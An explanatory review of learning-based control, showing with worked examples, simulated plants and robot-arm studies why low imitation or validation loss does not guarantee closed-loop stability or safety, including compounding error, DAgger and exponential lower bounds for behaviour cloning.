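# Training Losses and Safe Behaviour in Learned Control Systems

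## Training losses, controllers and the safety of what is executed

Control engineering is the study of how to make physical systems behave as intended by measuring and acting on them. In cruise control, for example, a computer measures the car's speed, compares it with the driver's setting and adjusts the throttle. Engineers traditionally derived the rules for such adjustments from a mathematical model of the machine. Many now obtain them by machine learning, in which an optimiser adjusts the numbers inside a program until a training score is low. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of attempts to combine the two approaches while keeping the older one's safety guarantees. This is difficult because a training score usually measures single decisions, or the numbers used to make them, while safety depends on everything that happens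 after the machine starts.

The *plant* is the physical system being controlled. Its *state*, written x, is the list of quantities that describe it at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. The *policy*, or controller, turns measurements into an *action*, written u, such as a braking force. The plant then moves to a new state, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), where f describes the physics and t counts time steps. Fuller models add a term for disturbances such as wind and friction.

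A policy has *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that determine which action it takes for each measurement. A simple controller may have only one, a *gain* that multiplies the measured error. In a neural network the parameters are the weights, and the largest robot policies have billions of them. Schoellig and colleagues write θ for both, since in both cases learning means choosing θ to make some score J(θ) small.

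Control differs from most prediction problems because it involves *feedback*. If a policy steers slightly too far left, it changes what the camera shows next and therefore what the policy does next, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph has no effect on the next. A policy whose actions affect its later inputs is operating in *closed loop*, and one closed-loop run, in simulation or on hardware, is a *rollout*. An *open-loop* test instead scores the policy on fixed recordings, where its mistakes don't affect later inputs. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) describes how, once a network trained offline has any influence over the plant, the states it encounters stop following the distribution of the training recordings.

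*Behaviour cloning* is the plainest way to learn a policy. An expert controls the plant, a computer records pairs of states and expert actions, and an optimiser fits the policy to those pairs like any other table of inputs and answers. The expert may be a person, or a good controller that is too slow for everyday use. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, write the loss as

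J(θ) = (1/2N) Σ ‖π_θ(x_i) − ū_i‖²,

where π_θ(x_i) is the policy's action at the recorded state x_i, ū_i is the expert's action there, and N is the number of pairs. A score of this kind, which compares a model's outputs with target outputs on recorded data, is a *supervised loss*.

### Scores on parameters and conditions on runs

A *parameter-space objective* is a training objective on parameters or one-step outputs that a computer can evaluate without running the plant. The term covers both training a model to predict a conventional controller's gains, scored by the distance between predicted and reference gains, and fitting a network's weights with the behaviour-cloning loss above.

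The proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, which runs most feedback loops in practice, computes its action from the present error, the running sum of past errors and the latest change in the error, each multiplied by its own gain. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc, 2026) restates the classical result that this controller is exactly a small recurrent network (a network with memory). The memory holds the running sum and the last error, and three trainable weights turn the memory and the present error into an action. The weights determine the gains and vice versa, so the plant behaves the same whichever set describes the controller, but the same mistake can have a different size in each. Two of the weights contain the derivative gain divided by the sampling period, so at a hundred measurements a second a mistake of 0.1 in that gain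 becomes a mistake of 10 in each of those two weights.

An *outcome-level constraint* is a condition on the states and actions that occur when the policy runs, such as a drone never touching the wall or a tank never overflowing. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form, V₁(θ) = E[g₁(s, a)] ≤ 0, where s and a are the complete sequences of states and actions in a run, g₁ is a score on those sequences, and E is the average over runs. V₁ is a function of the parameters θ, as J(θ) is, but θ affects V₁ through the plant, so evaluating V₁ requires rollouts or a model of the physics. The behaviour-cloning loss does not contain the plant dynamics f, so it can have the same value for a bicycle and a crane.

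### Two gains with the same error

A plant whose state is a single number is enough to show that a controller's training loss does not determine its safety. Let x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t). With no control, the state grows by a fifth at every step. Each run starts at x = 1, and |x| must never exceed 2. The expert uses u = −0.5x, which gives x(t+1) = 0.7x(t), so the state shrinks towards zero.

Suppose training yields a policy u = kx, with k = −0.15 in one case and k = −0.85 in another. Both gains differ from the expert's by 0.35, so both policies have a squared action error of 0.1225x² at any state x. Their mean squared errors are therefore equal on any dataset, including new recordings, and are about 0.024 over the first ten states of the expert's own run.

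The two gains produce different behaviour in closed loop. With a gain of −0.15, x(t+1) = 1.05x(t), so the state grows slowly, reaching 1.98 at step 14 and exceeding the limit at step 15, with 2.08. With a gain of −0.85, x(t+1) = 0.35x(t), and the state is below 0.05 after three steps.

| Gain k | Distance from expert's gain | Squared action error at x = 1 | Closed loop | State at step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
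| −0.50 (expert) | 0 | 0 | 0.7x | 0.005 |
| −0.15 | 0.35 | 0.1225 | 1.05x | 2.08, over the limit |
| −0.85 | 0.35 | 0.1225 | 0.35x | under 0.001 |
| −1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.3x | under 0.001 |

The gain in the last row, −1.5, is safe even though its squared error is about eight times that of the other two learned gains. The state changes sign at each step but shrinks toward zero. Choosing between −0.15 and −1.5 by the loss would select −0.15, which fails.

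The plant's dynamics explain this. With u = kx, the closed loop is x(t+1) = (1.2 + k)x(t), so the state shrinks exactly when |1.2 + k| < 1, that is, when k is between −2.2 and −0.2. The expert's gain is 0.3 from one edge of that interval and 1.7 from the other, but squared error penalises deviations in both directions equally. Havens and Hu (2021), in *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies*, use the same condition for linear plants with many state variables, where the gain is a matrix K and every eigenvalue of the closed-loop matrix A + BK must have magnitude below 1. They warn that plain behaviour cloning may need many demonstrations before its solution satisfies this condition.

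Training further to reduce the loss works on this plant, because every gain within 0.3 of the expert's is safe. But that margin depends on the plant's factor of 1.2, not on the data. On a plant with a factor of 1.45, the same expert still succeeds, with a closed loop of 0.95x, and the margin drops to 0.05. Recordings from a plant with several state variables may also contain no data in the direction in which the plant diverges. For example, *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (2021) gives a linear case in which a learned gain has zero training loss and the imitation error can still grow exponentially.

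Another reply is to drop the expert and score the plant's next state directly. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues train their three weights this way, on the expected cost of one transition, with penalties on the next state and on the action. They do not claim that the resulting one-step optimum stabilises the plant over a long run, and the scalar plant bears out their caution. If the cost is (1.2x + u)² + 7u², the best single action at every state is u = −0.15x, exactly the controller that breaks the limit at step 15. (With an action penalty below 5 instead of 7, the one-step optimum is stable.)

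A rollout separates the two gains if it is long enough; at step 10 the bad one has only reached 1.63. Trained robots show similar gaps between offline scores and closed-loop runs, though in task success rather than safety. In simulated robotic chess, *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) reports open-loop action errors of 22 to 24 millimetres for five models whose success rates ranged from 8% to 48%. On a real arm, Cowling's *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) reports that the policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs.

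### Failure sets and safe sets

In the scalar example, the states with |x| above 2 make up the *failure set*, the states that must never occur. Some of the remaining states are also unsafe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it would need about 125 metres.

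Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works out the boundary of the *safe set* for a robot moving in a straight line towards a wall. At speed v and with maximum deceleration ū, the robot needs a distance of v²/(2ū) to stop, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. A robot closer to the wall than its stopping distance has not yet collided but is certain to. The safe set excludes such states and contains only those from which some policy can keep the system out of the failure set forever. Derajić calls this the maximal safe set and others call it the viability kernel, while Hobbs and colleagues use "safe set" for any permitted region that the system, under a given controller, never leaves.

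The scalar plant also has doomed states if its actuator is limited, for example to |u| ≤ 0.2. From x = 1.5, the strongest correction gives 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6, then 1.72, 1.86 and 2.04, so every policy fails by the fourth step. The actuator can keep the state from growing only where the growth per step, 0.2|x|, is at most 0.2, so the safe set is |x| ≤ 1, half of the permitted range.

Starting in the safe set guarantees only that some policy would keep the system safe. Without the actuator limit, x = 1 is well within the safe set, but the gain of −0.15 still drives the state to failure. Hobbs and colleagues therefore treat safety as a property of the closed loop, which has no meaning until one specifies a controller.

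### How strict the requirement is

Disturbances make runs differ, so a requirement also has to specify how often a violation may occur. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels.

At the weakest level, the designer only encourages safety, with a penalty for violations or a budget on their average cost. The budget, E[Σ c(x, u)] ≤ d, requires safety only *in expectation*. Suppose c is 1 for each step in the failure set and 0 otherwise, and d = 1. A policy can then meet the budget by spending one step in the failure set on every run, or by avoiding it in 99 of every 100 runs and spending 100 steps there in the other. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects to budgets because they permit catastrophic failures as long as those are rare.

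Safety *with high probability* limits the share of runs that contain any failure. Mestres and colleagues require the state to stay in the permitted set over the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, this rules out the policy that fails briefly on every run but allows the one that fails badly in one run out of a hundred. The two requirements are therefore not equivalent, although a tight enough budget implies the probabilistic one, because if the expected number of failing steps is at most δ, the chance of any failing step is also at most δ. Brunke and colleagues instead state their probabilistic level for each time step separately, which can allow many more runs to fail. If failures were independent, a 99.9% chance of safety at each step would give only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps without a failure.

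Safety *without exception* allows no failing run. Oh and colleagues call it categorical safety and define it as avoiding the failure set at all times with probability 1. A proof of such safety still depends on a model of the plant and on assumed limits to the disturbances, and Hobbs and colleagues note that the guarantee no longer holds if the real system differs significantly from the model.

Engineers can impose a safety requirement on a learned controller at five points. The first is the training data. For *OopsieVerse* (2026), a robot manipulation benchmark, researchers discarded demonstrations in which any object's simulated health fell below 95, and the policies they then trained completed more tasks safely. The second is the objective, which can include the requirement as a penalty or a cost budget alongside the task score. The third is the weight update. Mestres and colleagues consider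 only parameter changes that meet a condition for keeping the constraint, and choose the one closest to the change that most improves the task. The fourth is the executed action, where a safety filter can replace a dangerous command just before it reaches the plant. The fifth is after training, when engineers can check the finished policy by proof or by test before anyone relies on it.

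## Offline error compared with actual runs on a simulated plant and a robot arm

In the scalar example, the expert and the learned policy worked from the same measurement, but often the expert has information that the policy lacks. *From Privileged Control to Deployable Adaptation* (Niu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) simulates a plant whose behaviour depends on two numbers that only the expert can see. It compares how closely five learned controllers match the expert offline with how well each one performs when run on the plant.

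### A plant with an unknown gain and disturbance

The task is to bring a quantity x₁ to a target r, but the action u reaches x₁ only through a second quantity, x₂:

rate of change of x₁ = a·x₂ + d

rate of change of x₂ = u

Here a is the plant's *input gain*, which sets how strongly x₂ moves x₁, and d is a disturbance that pushes x₁ directly. Both can change during a run. The deployed controller can measure x₁ and x₂ but not a or d.

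In a simulator the engineers set a and d themselves, so they can build an expert that uses them. The expert finds the value of x₂ at which the remaining error, e = r − x₁, would shrink at a rate proportional to its size, and then drives x₂ towards that value:

x₂* = (k₁e − d)/a,  u = k₂(x₂* − x₂),

with k₁ = 10 and k₂ = 100. Niu and colleagues record this expert under many combinations of a and d, then train a student that receives only the measurements and the target.

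The obvious student, a network that copies the expert's action, cannot succeed from the current measurements alone. Suppose the target is 1, x₁ and x₂ are both 0, and there is no disturbance. The expert's action is then 1,000 if a = 1 and 10,000 if a = 0.1. The measurements are identical in the two cases, so the network must output the same action for both. If it were trained with squared error on equal amounts of each, it would output 5,500, which is far from both correct actions. More data or a larger network would not help, because the value of a cannot be determined from these measurements.

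Past measurements can supply the gain a. The velocity of x₁ is a·x₂ + d, so one reading gives one equation with two unknowns. Readings at different values of x₂ lie on a line with slope a and intercept d. If x₂ has hardly varied, though, the measurements contain almost no information about a.

### From an error in the gain to an error in the action

The expert's formula uses both hidden numbers, but a little algebra removes one of them. The controller samples the plant 10,000 times a second. Let v be the measured velocity of x₁, that is, its change since the last sample divided by the sampling period, and let x₂⁻ be the previous value of x₂. The plant's equation gives v = a·x₂⁻ + d, and therefore d = v − a·x₂⁻. Putting this into the expert's formula gives

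u = k₂[(k₁e − v)/a + x₂⁻ − x₂].

The disturbance has dropped out, and the only unmeasured quantity left is 1/a, the inverse gain. Write α for its true value and q for k₁e − v, the gap between the velocity the expert wants and the velocity x₁ has. Niu and colleagues keep this formula fixed and train a small network only to estimate α, from measurements spread over the last tenth of a second. If the estimate is α̂, subtracting the expert's action from the student's leaves

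action error = k₂ · q · (α̂ − α).

The effect of an estimate that is off by 0.5 therefore depends on q. When the motion of x₁ is close to the expert's target, with q = 0.01, the action is off by 0.5. In the start-up example q is 10, and the same error puts the action off by 500, half of what the expert would apply at a = 1. A loss that averages the squared error in α over all samples counts the two errors equally. Most of those samples also come from periods when q is small and errors in α change the action least.

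### Five controllers, offline and in closed loop

One remedy is to give more weight to training samples with a large q. Niu and colleagues tried this, two other ways of training the inverse-gain estimator, and two networks that output the action directly. The tracking error in the table is the root-mean-square distance between x₁ and its target.

| Controller | Normalised action error | Closed loop |
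|---|---|---|
| Direct action, current measurements | 0.396 | Failed 4 of 4 runs |
| Direct action, with history | 0.345 | Failed 4 of 4 runs |
| Inverse gain, samples weighted equally | 0.205 | Tracking error 0.0110 |
| Inverse gain, labels computed from expert actions | 0.175 | Tracking error 0.0116 |
| Inverse gain, samples weighted by q | 0.161 | Tracking error 0.0128 |

Adding history to the direct network cut its action error by 13%, but all of its runs still failed. Among the three controllers that worked, the closer a controller's actions were to the expert's, the worse it tracked. I would not put much weight on this alone, since the best and worst differ by 16% and there is only one figure per controller.

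The offline error was also higher for both failing networks than for any of the three working ones, but it does not show where between 0.205 and 0.345 failure begins.

A student can perform better by departing from the expert. In a test with a = 1 and a sudden disturbance, the student's largest action was about three times the expert's, but its tracking error was lower, at 0.0009 compared with 0.0032. When the gain was 0.1, the expert tracked better.

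Distance between parameters is also a poor guide to performance for the conventional controller in the comparison. This controller uses a disturbance observer, which estimates all departures from the nominal model as one disturbance. The parameter L sets how fast the estimate adapts. Over four test runs, L = 19,000 gave the lowest average tracking error, and L = 15,000 was almost as good. All four runs diverged at L = 20,000, yet a score based on distance from the best setting would rank 20,000 above 15,000.

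In eight longer runs with new disturbances, the student's tracking error was about 69% lower than the observer's at its best setting. The observer assumes a = 1 throughout, and Niu and colleagues accept that gain scheduling or adaptive control might also have closed the gap.

### What the stability certificate covers

The fixed formula also allows proofs about whole runs. Niu and colleagues track the product a·α̂, the relative gain, which equals 1 when the estimate is exact. If a and d are constant and the actuator stays within its limits, the closed loop is linear, and the plant's gain and the network's estimate affect it only through this product.

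The proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of the distance from the target condition that must fall at every step. Niu and colleagues found one quadratic function of the tracking error and the two latest velocities that falls at relative gains of both 0.1 and 4. Because the closed-loop matrix depends linearly on the relative gain, the same function falls for every value in between, even if the value changes at each sample. The error therefore still shrinks to zero when the estimate is anywhere from a tenth of the true inverse gain to four times it. Like the interval of safe gains for the scalar plant, this range comes from the dynamics and is not centred on the correct value.

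The guarantee covers only stability, which does not ensure that the state stays out of a failure set. With the published constants, the bound allows the state to grow to about 24 times its initial size before it shrinks, so the certificate alone does not guarantee that x₁ stays away from a nearby limit.

The theorem's conditions can also fail. In a separate set of recordings, 99.93% of the histories gave a relative gain inside the interval, but the controller does not enforce this. At 10,000 samples a second, the other 0.07% averages about seven samples a second. The theorem also excludes saturated actuators and covers the plant only between jumps in a or d.

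The controller also amplifies measurement noise, because it computes velocity by dividing a small difference by 0.0001 seconds. Noise of 0.001 in x₁ becomes a velocity error of about 14, larger than the q of 10 in the start-up example. At that noise level the student saturated its actuator and failed the difficult test case, though it handled a tenth as much noise. All of this evidence comes from simulations of a plant whose equations and sampling order the designers knew exactly.

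### Held-out error on a robot arm

Cowling made a similar comparison on a physical robot, the SO-101, a low-cost arm with five joints and a gripper. The arm has 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket, with two red balls nearby as distractors. One operator recorded 225 demonstrations by remote control. Cowling held back 25 for scoring and trained policies on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 of the others, usually several times with different random seeds.

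The study covers four families of policy that all turn camera images and joint positions into a short sequence of future joint positions. ACT predicts the sequence directly. Diffusion Policy starts with random noise and refines it into a sequence. SmolVLA and π0.5 are vision-language-action models, which also take a written instruction. Their developers had already trained them on data from other robots. Cowling trained Diffusion Policy both on the original demonstrations and on copies without the pause at the start. In total, the study includes 930 rollouts of 82 checkpoints (saved copies of a policy's weights).

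The families' training losses are not comparable. ACT's loss is an error in the predicted actions, while the other three losses measure how well a network repairs a demonstration that the training program has deliberately corrupted with noise. Cowling therefore scored the actions themselves:

action error = (1/NHJ) Σ |û − ū|.

The sum runs over N recorded frames, the H future steps that the robot would execute before planning again, and J = 6 joints. For each frame, step and joint, û is the predicted position and ū is the demonstrated position.

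Cowling related this score to success using Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings and ignores the sizes of the gaps between values. It is −1 if a lower error always goes with a higher success rate, 0 if the orderings are unrelated, and +1 if a lower error always goes with a lower success rate.

| Policy | Correlation of error with success | Expected from amount of data alone | Among models trained on the same data |
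|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, as recorded | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The error adds little information about a model's success rate beyond what the number of demonstrations already provides. The encouraging correlations in the first column, especially for ACT, could arise simply because more demonstrations both lower the error and raise the success rate. Cowling simulated results in which success depended only on the number of demonstrations and obtained nearly the same correlations. Among models trained on the same demonstrations, none of the correlations differs reliably from zero.

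Part of the reason is that ten rollouts measure a policy poorly. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) describes the robot runs and reports that repeat tests of the same checkpoint differed by an average of two successes in ten. If two models are equally good, the offline error has no real difference to detect. SmolVLA is a clearer case because its seeds differed by more than chance. With 200 demonstrations, the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten runs for the four seeds, while their action errors differed by about 1%.

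Between policy families, the relation reverses, and families with higher error tend to succeed more often. At 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success is +0.90. With only five entries, this means the two rankings differ by a swap of one neighbouring pair, and random rankings would agree at least this well about one time in 24.

The scores also cover different lengths of time. Cowling scored ACT over 100 steps, SmolVLA and π0.5 over 50, and Diffusion Policy over 24. Errors grow further into the future, which is partly why ACT has the highest error and Diffusion Policy the lowest. The +0.90 is good evidence against using this score to choose between families, but weak evidence that closer imitation makes a robot worse.

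### The arm that never starts

Diffusion Policy trained on the demonstrations as recorded had the lowest held-out error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs. In 106 of the runs, the arm never left its starting position.

Much of this happens because each recording begins with a pause, typically of 2.8 seconds, before the operator moves, so the correct action in the first frames is to hold still. A policy that holds still in those frames scores well, and because the next frames come from the recording whatever the policy does, they soon show the arm moving. On the robot, holding still leaves the camera image almost unchanged, so the policy keeps holding still until time runs out. Held-out demonstrations cannot contain this failure because the operator always moved eventually.

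Cowling tested this directly by cutting the pause out of the recordings and retraining the models. The arm then failed to start in 15 of 150 runs and succeeded in 49. The retrained models had slightly higher held-out errors, but Cowling measured them on trimmed recordings, so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier errors.

The pause does not fully explain the failures to start, because ACT and π0.5 learned from the same untrimmed recordings and always started. Lighting also mattered. Cowling ran the main tests in dimmer light than the demonstrations, and in brighter light five of the Diffusion Policy checkpoints started in 16 of 50 runs instead of 2.

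The study shows that a low offline error can miss the most common failure in closed loop, an arm that never moves. Because a motionless arm hits nothing, this finding bears on safety only indirectly. Cowling does report harmful outcomes, counting 127 collisions across the 1,340 runs in the wider set. Of these, 79 knocked the ball out of play and 48 involved the basket, the table or a camera. The correlations between held-out error and success do not show whether held-out error predicts collisions. The results also come from one task on one arm.

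### Where offline error does track success

The offline score predicted success much better in runs where the arm started moving. For SmolVLA, action error correlated only weakly with how often the arm started (−0.18), but strongly with success in the runs where it did (−0.81). Error levels for SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared fairly because both scores cover 50 steps. At 200 demonstrations, their errors were 4.98 and 5.11, and they succeeded in 71% and 73% of the runs that started. Across all runs, SmolVLA succeeded in 38% and π0.5 in 73%, and SmolVLA's failures to start accounted for almost all of the difference.

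The correlation of −0.81 supports the use of offline scores, but the models were trained on between 12 and 200 demonstrations, so the amount of data may again account for much of it. Deciding which runs to include in the calculation also requires running the robot.

Cowling still recommends held-out action error for deciding when to stop training and for spotting broken training runs. Validation loss, the training loss computed on held-out demonstrations, is less suitable for Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA. Their validation loss rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error of the two models' actions stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have ended all of those runs a tenth of the way through.

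Robot-learning researchers have known for some time that the model with the lowest validation loss may not perform best. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, tested every checkpoint in simulation and found that the one with the lowest validation loss performed 10% to 100% worse than the best. The chess experiments in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* gave each model 1,000 simulated trials. A model trained on 100 demonstrations had its lowest validation loss after about 2,000 updates, but at that point it never succeeded. By the end of training, its loss had more than doubled and its success rate had risen to 10%.

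To make offline error a better predictor of success, *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts errors only during critical moments, such as grasping or inserting an object, and adjusts for small differences in timing. Across 27 simulated policies, this strengthened the rank correlation with success from −0.61 to −0.87. The ordinary score ranked policies perfectly when only the length of training varied, but almost exactly backwards (a correlation of +0.90) when only the amount of data varied. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) reports policies that did better on precise tasks without a lower validation loss, and proposes measuring how far an action lies from plausible expert actions.

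In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) isolate the effect of timing. They disturbed the actions of one trained policy for a simulated box-packing task, either slightly throughout the run or more strongly only at bottlenecks, such as aligning the lid with the box. Both disturbances changed the mean squared error by about 2.5%, but success fell by 4 percentage points with the slight disturbance and by 40 with the one at bottlenecks. The same pattern appears in Niu and colleagues' formula, where q determines how much a given mistake matters.

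Kim and colleagues' score sets a tolerance for each moment based on how much successful runs vary, and gives less weight to whatever follows a large deviation. In 1,800 runs on real robots, it ranked checkpoints better than validation loss did. Validation loss ranked Diffusion Policy's checkpoints in reverse order, but agreed moderately with success for π0.5. The score cannot show whether a policy would recover from its own mistakes, and Kim and colleagues advise testing the selected checkpoints on the robot before relying on them.

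## Why small imitation errors can grow exponentially in a stable system

In closed loop, a policy's mistakes can take the plant to states unlike any in the demonstrations, where the policy is more likely to make another mistake and push the plant further away. Roboticists call this *compounding error*. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived an upper bound on the total error, and this bound grows with the square of the length of the run.

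Suppose that on the expert's states, the policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε at each step. The probability of at least one mistake in a run of T steps is then at most Tε. After the first mistake, the policy may be wrong at every remaining step, so a run can contain up to T mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most T²ε. If ε is one in 10,000 and the run has 1,000 steps, the bound is 100 mistakes, whereas the policy would average 0.1 if it encountered only the expert's states. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) points out that some problems produce growth that is quadratic in T.

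### DAgger: labels for the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The expert first controls the plant, and an optimiser fits a policy to the recording. That policy then takes control, and the expert labels each state the policy reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The optimiser fits a new policy to the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats.

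They tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. With plain cloning, extra laps by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and never showed the kart recovering from an error. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In a Super Mario game, cloned controllers often got stuck against obstacles, much as Cowling's arm stayed in its starting position. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the demonstrations included no states right next to one.

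DAgger's guarantee depends on a number u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost of a run is at most about uTε, where ε is now the error on the states that the learned policies visit. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to T. If a mistake is irrecoverable, such as an action that takes the plant out of its safe set, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. The early policies must also make mistakes before the expert can label the resulting states, which is harmless in a game but could damage a real machine.

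### Continuous actions and stable plants

The classical ε is the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's. This suits a choice such as whether to press a button, but a learned steering angle almost never equals the expert's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a learner can estimate a smooth function from exact samples with an error that shrinks towards zero and still disagree with it with probability 1. In that case ε = 1 and the quadratic bound is useless. Rounding the actions to a grid restores exact agreement, but the rounding errors can compound.

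Their own result concerns a learner whose only information is n demonstrations, each H steps long. The learner doesn't know the plant's dynamics and can't experiment on the plant or question the expert. The expert is deterministic and smooth, meaning that its actions vary gradually with the state.

The plant is also stable in a strong sense. Take two runs that start in different states and receive different actions. After t steps, the distance between their states is at most

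Cρᵗ · (initial distance) + C Σ ρᵗ⁻ᵏ · (difference between the actions at step k),

where C is at least 1 and ρ is between 0 and 1. The effect of any one disturbance therefore fades geometrically. If two runs start together and their actions never differ by more than δ, their states never differ by more than Cδ/(1 − ρ). Simchowitz and colleagues require this both of the plant on its own and of the plant under the expert's control.

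In a stable system, small imitation errors are guaranteed to have small effects only if the errors stay small. They may grow because a learned policy reacts to the state. If it reacts wrongly to a deviation, a larger deviation produces a larger action error, which enlarges the deviation further. The policy's feedback can thus make a stable plant unstable.

### Two plants with identical demonstrations

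The proof uses two plants, each with its own expert. Each plant has two state variables, p and q, and two actions, u₁ and u₂. A prime marks the value at the next step. The constants below come from one setting of the parameter in the construction by Simchowitz and colleagues.

Plant A: p′ = 1.25p + 0.375q + u₁,  q′ = −0.375p + 0.5q + u₂

Plant B: p′ = −0.9375p + 0.375q + u₁,  q′ = 0.5q + u₂

Expert A: u₁ = −1.25p − 0.375q,  u₂ = 0.375p

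Expert B: u₁ = 0.9375p − 0.375q,  u₂ = 0

Without control, the state of either plant eventually shrinks to zero. With its own expert, each plant follows p′ = 0 and q′ = 0.5q, so it settles faster. If each plant is controlled by the other's expert, p more than doubles in size at every step.

If every demonstration starts with p = 0, then in both plants p stays at zero, q halves at each step, and the expert applies u₁ = −0.375q and u₂ = 0. The recordings from the two plants are identical, so a learner cannot tell from any amount of this data which plant produced it.

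A policy that imitates these demonstrations has to use u₁ = −0.375q when p is zero. Near the origin any smooth policy is approximately linear, so u₁ is roughly ap − 0.375q, and the data contain no information about a. The closed loop is then p′ = (1.25 + a)p on plant A and p′ = (−0.9375 + a)p on plant B. Plant A is stable only if a is between −2.25 and −0.25, and plant B only if a is between −0.0625 and 1.9375. These intervals don't overlap, so every choice of a destabilises at least one plant. With the best compromise, a = −0.156, the magnitude of p grows by about 9% a step on both plants, or 88-fold after 50 steps.

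Doing nothing would keep both plants stable, but it would not imitate the expert. On plant A, a rise in p lowers q, and the lower q then pulls p back down. Copying the expert's −0.375q cancels this pull. The expert can safely cancel it because it also corrects p directly, but this correction never appears in the demonstrations.

Something must still move p away from zero. In the full construction, half of the demonstrations start in a separate region, where the right action is a complicated function of the state and takes the plant exactly to the origin. A learner can only estimate this function, so the plant lands slightly to one side of the origin, and the feedback then amplifies this error. The expert's runs from this region go straight to p = q = 0 and provide no information about a.

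### The five theorems

Simchowitz and colleagues turn this construction into a lower bound. In their first theorem, the error on the expert's states can shrink at a chosen rate as demonstrations accumulate, but on at least one plant in the family, the closed-loop error over H steps is larger by a factor of at least 1.05ᴴ, up to constants. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The growth stops at a limit that depends on how abruptly the policy may vary. The theorem covers every algorithm that returns a smooth policy with no memory, if any randomness in the policy is the same in every state. This includes offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data and rewards, even if the learner knows the true cost.

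The second theorem shows that, on tasks where the expert's cost is always zero, the imitator's cost reaches the exponential level with at least a fixed probability. A few terrible runs therefore can't account for the high average.

The third theorem extends the analysis to policies whose randomness varies with the state, but its conclusion is weaker. The error grows exponentially only up to a lower ceiling, and large errors may be rare. The ceiling still falls more slowly than the imitation error as data accumulate.

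The fourth theorem covers a plant that is unstable without the expert. The error can then grow like 2ᴴ for any policy, including one that is random, changes abruptly or uses the whole history of the run. The construction requires more state variables for longer tasks, with at least 43 for a task of 100 steps.

The fifth theorem shows that if the expert's states are spread out enough at each step, behaviour cloning with a smooth policy has a closed-loop error bound that grows only linearly with H, even on a plant that is unstable without control. In the example above, demonstrations with p slightly above or below zero would show whether the expert responds with −1.25p or 0.9375p.

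Giving the learner the dynamics would also remove the problem, since a learner with the dynamics of plant A could limit its search to policies that stabilise plant A.

### A trained policy that did worse than no control

Simchowitz and colleagues tested several methods on a four-dimensional version of plant A, with slightly weaker instability. They trained each policy on 8,192 demonstrations and ran it for up to 32 steps from 80 starting states. The expert always keeps p at zero, so they measured the largest value of p in each run.

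Plain cloning with a neural network showed strong compounding error, and during training its closed-loop error rose while its validation loss fell. Zero control and random actions produced larger deviations at first, but these did not accumulate. By the end of the longer runs, both did better than every learned policy. Diffusion policies did better than plain cloning, and better still when they executed four or eight actions before observing the state again, a practice called *action chunking*.

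The test used a plant designed to make cloning fail, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary robots have the same problem. But it confirms that the effect appears with standard networks and thousands of demonstrations, and that more training can make it worse.

### Policies that escape the bound

The exceptions are easiest to follow on the scalar plant from the opening section when the learner doesn't know the sign of its coefficient, so that x(t+1) = ±1.2x(t) + u(t). A policy u = kx gives a closed-loop factor of k + 1.2 or k − 1.2. These differ by 2.4, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1, as stability requires. Simchowitz and colleagues describe policies that avoid this problem by not meeting one of the first theorem's conditions.

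A policy with memory can try −1.2x at one step and +1.2x at the next. One of these actions cancels the state and the other multiplies it by 2.4, so x reaches zero within two steps. The policy could also work out the sign from a single transition and use the right action from then on.

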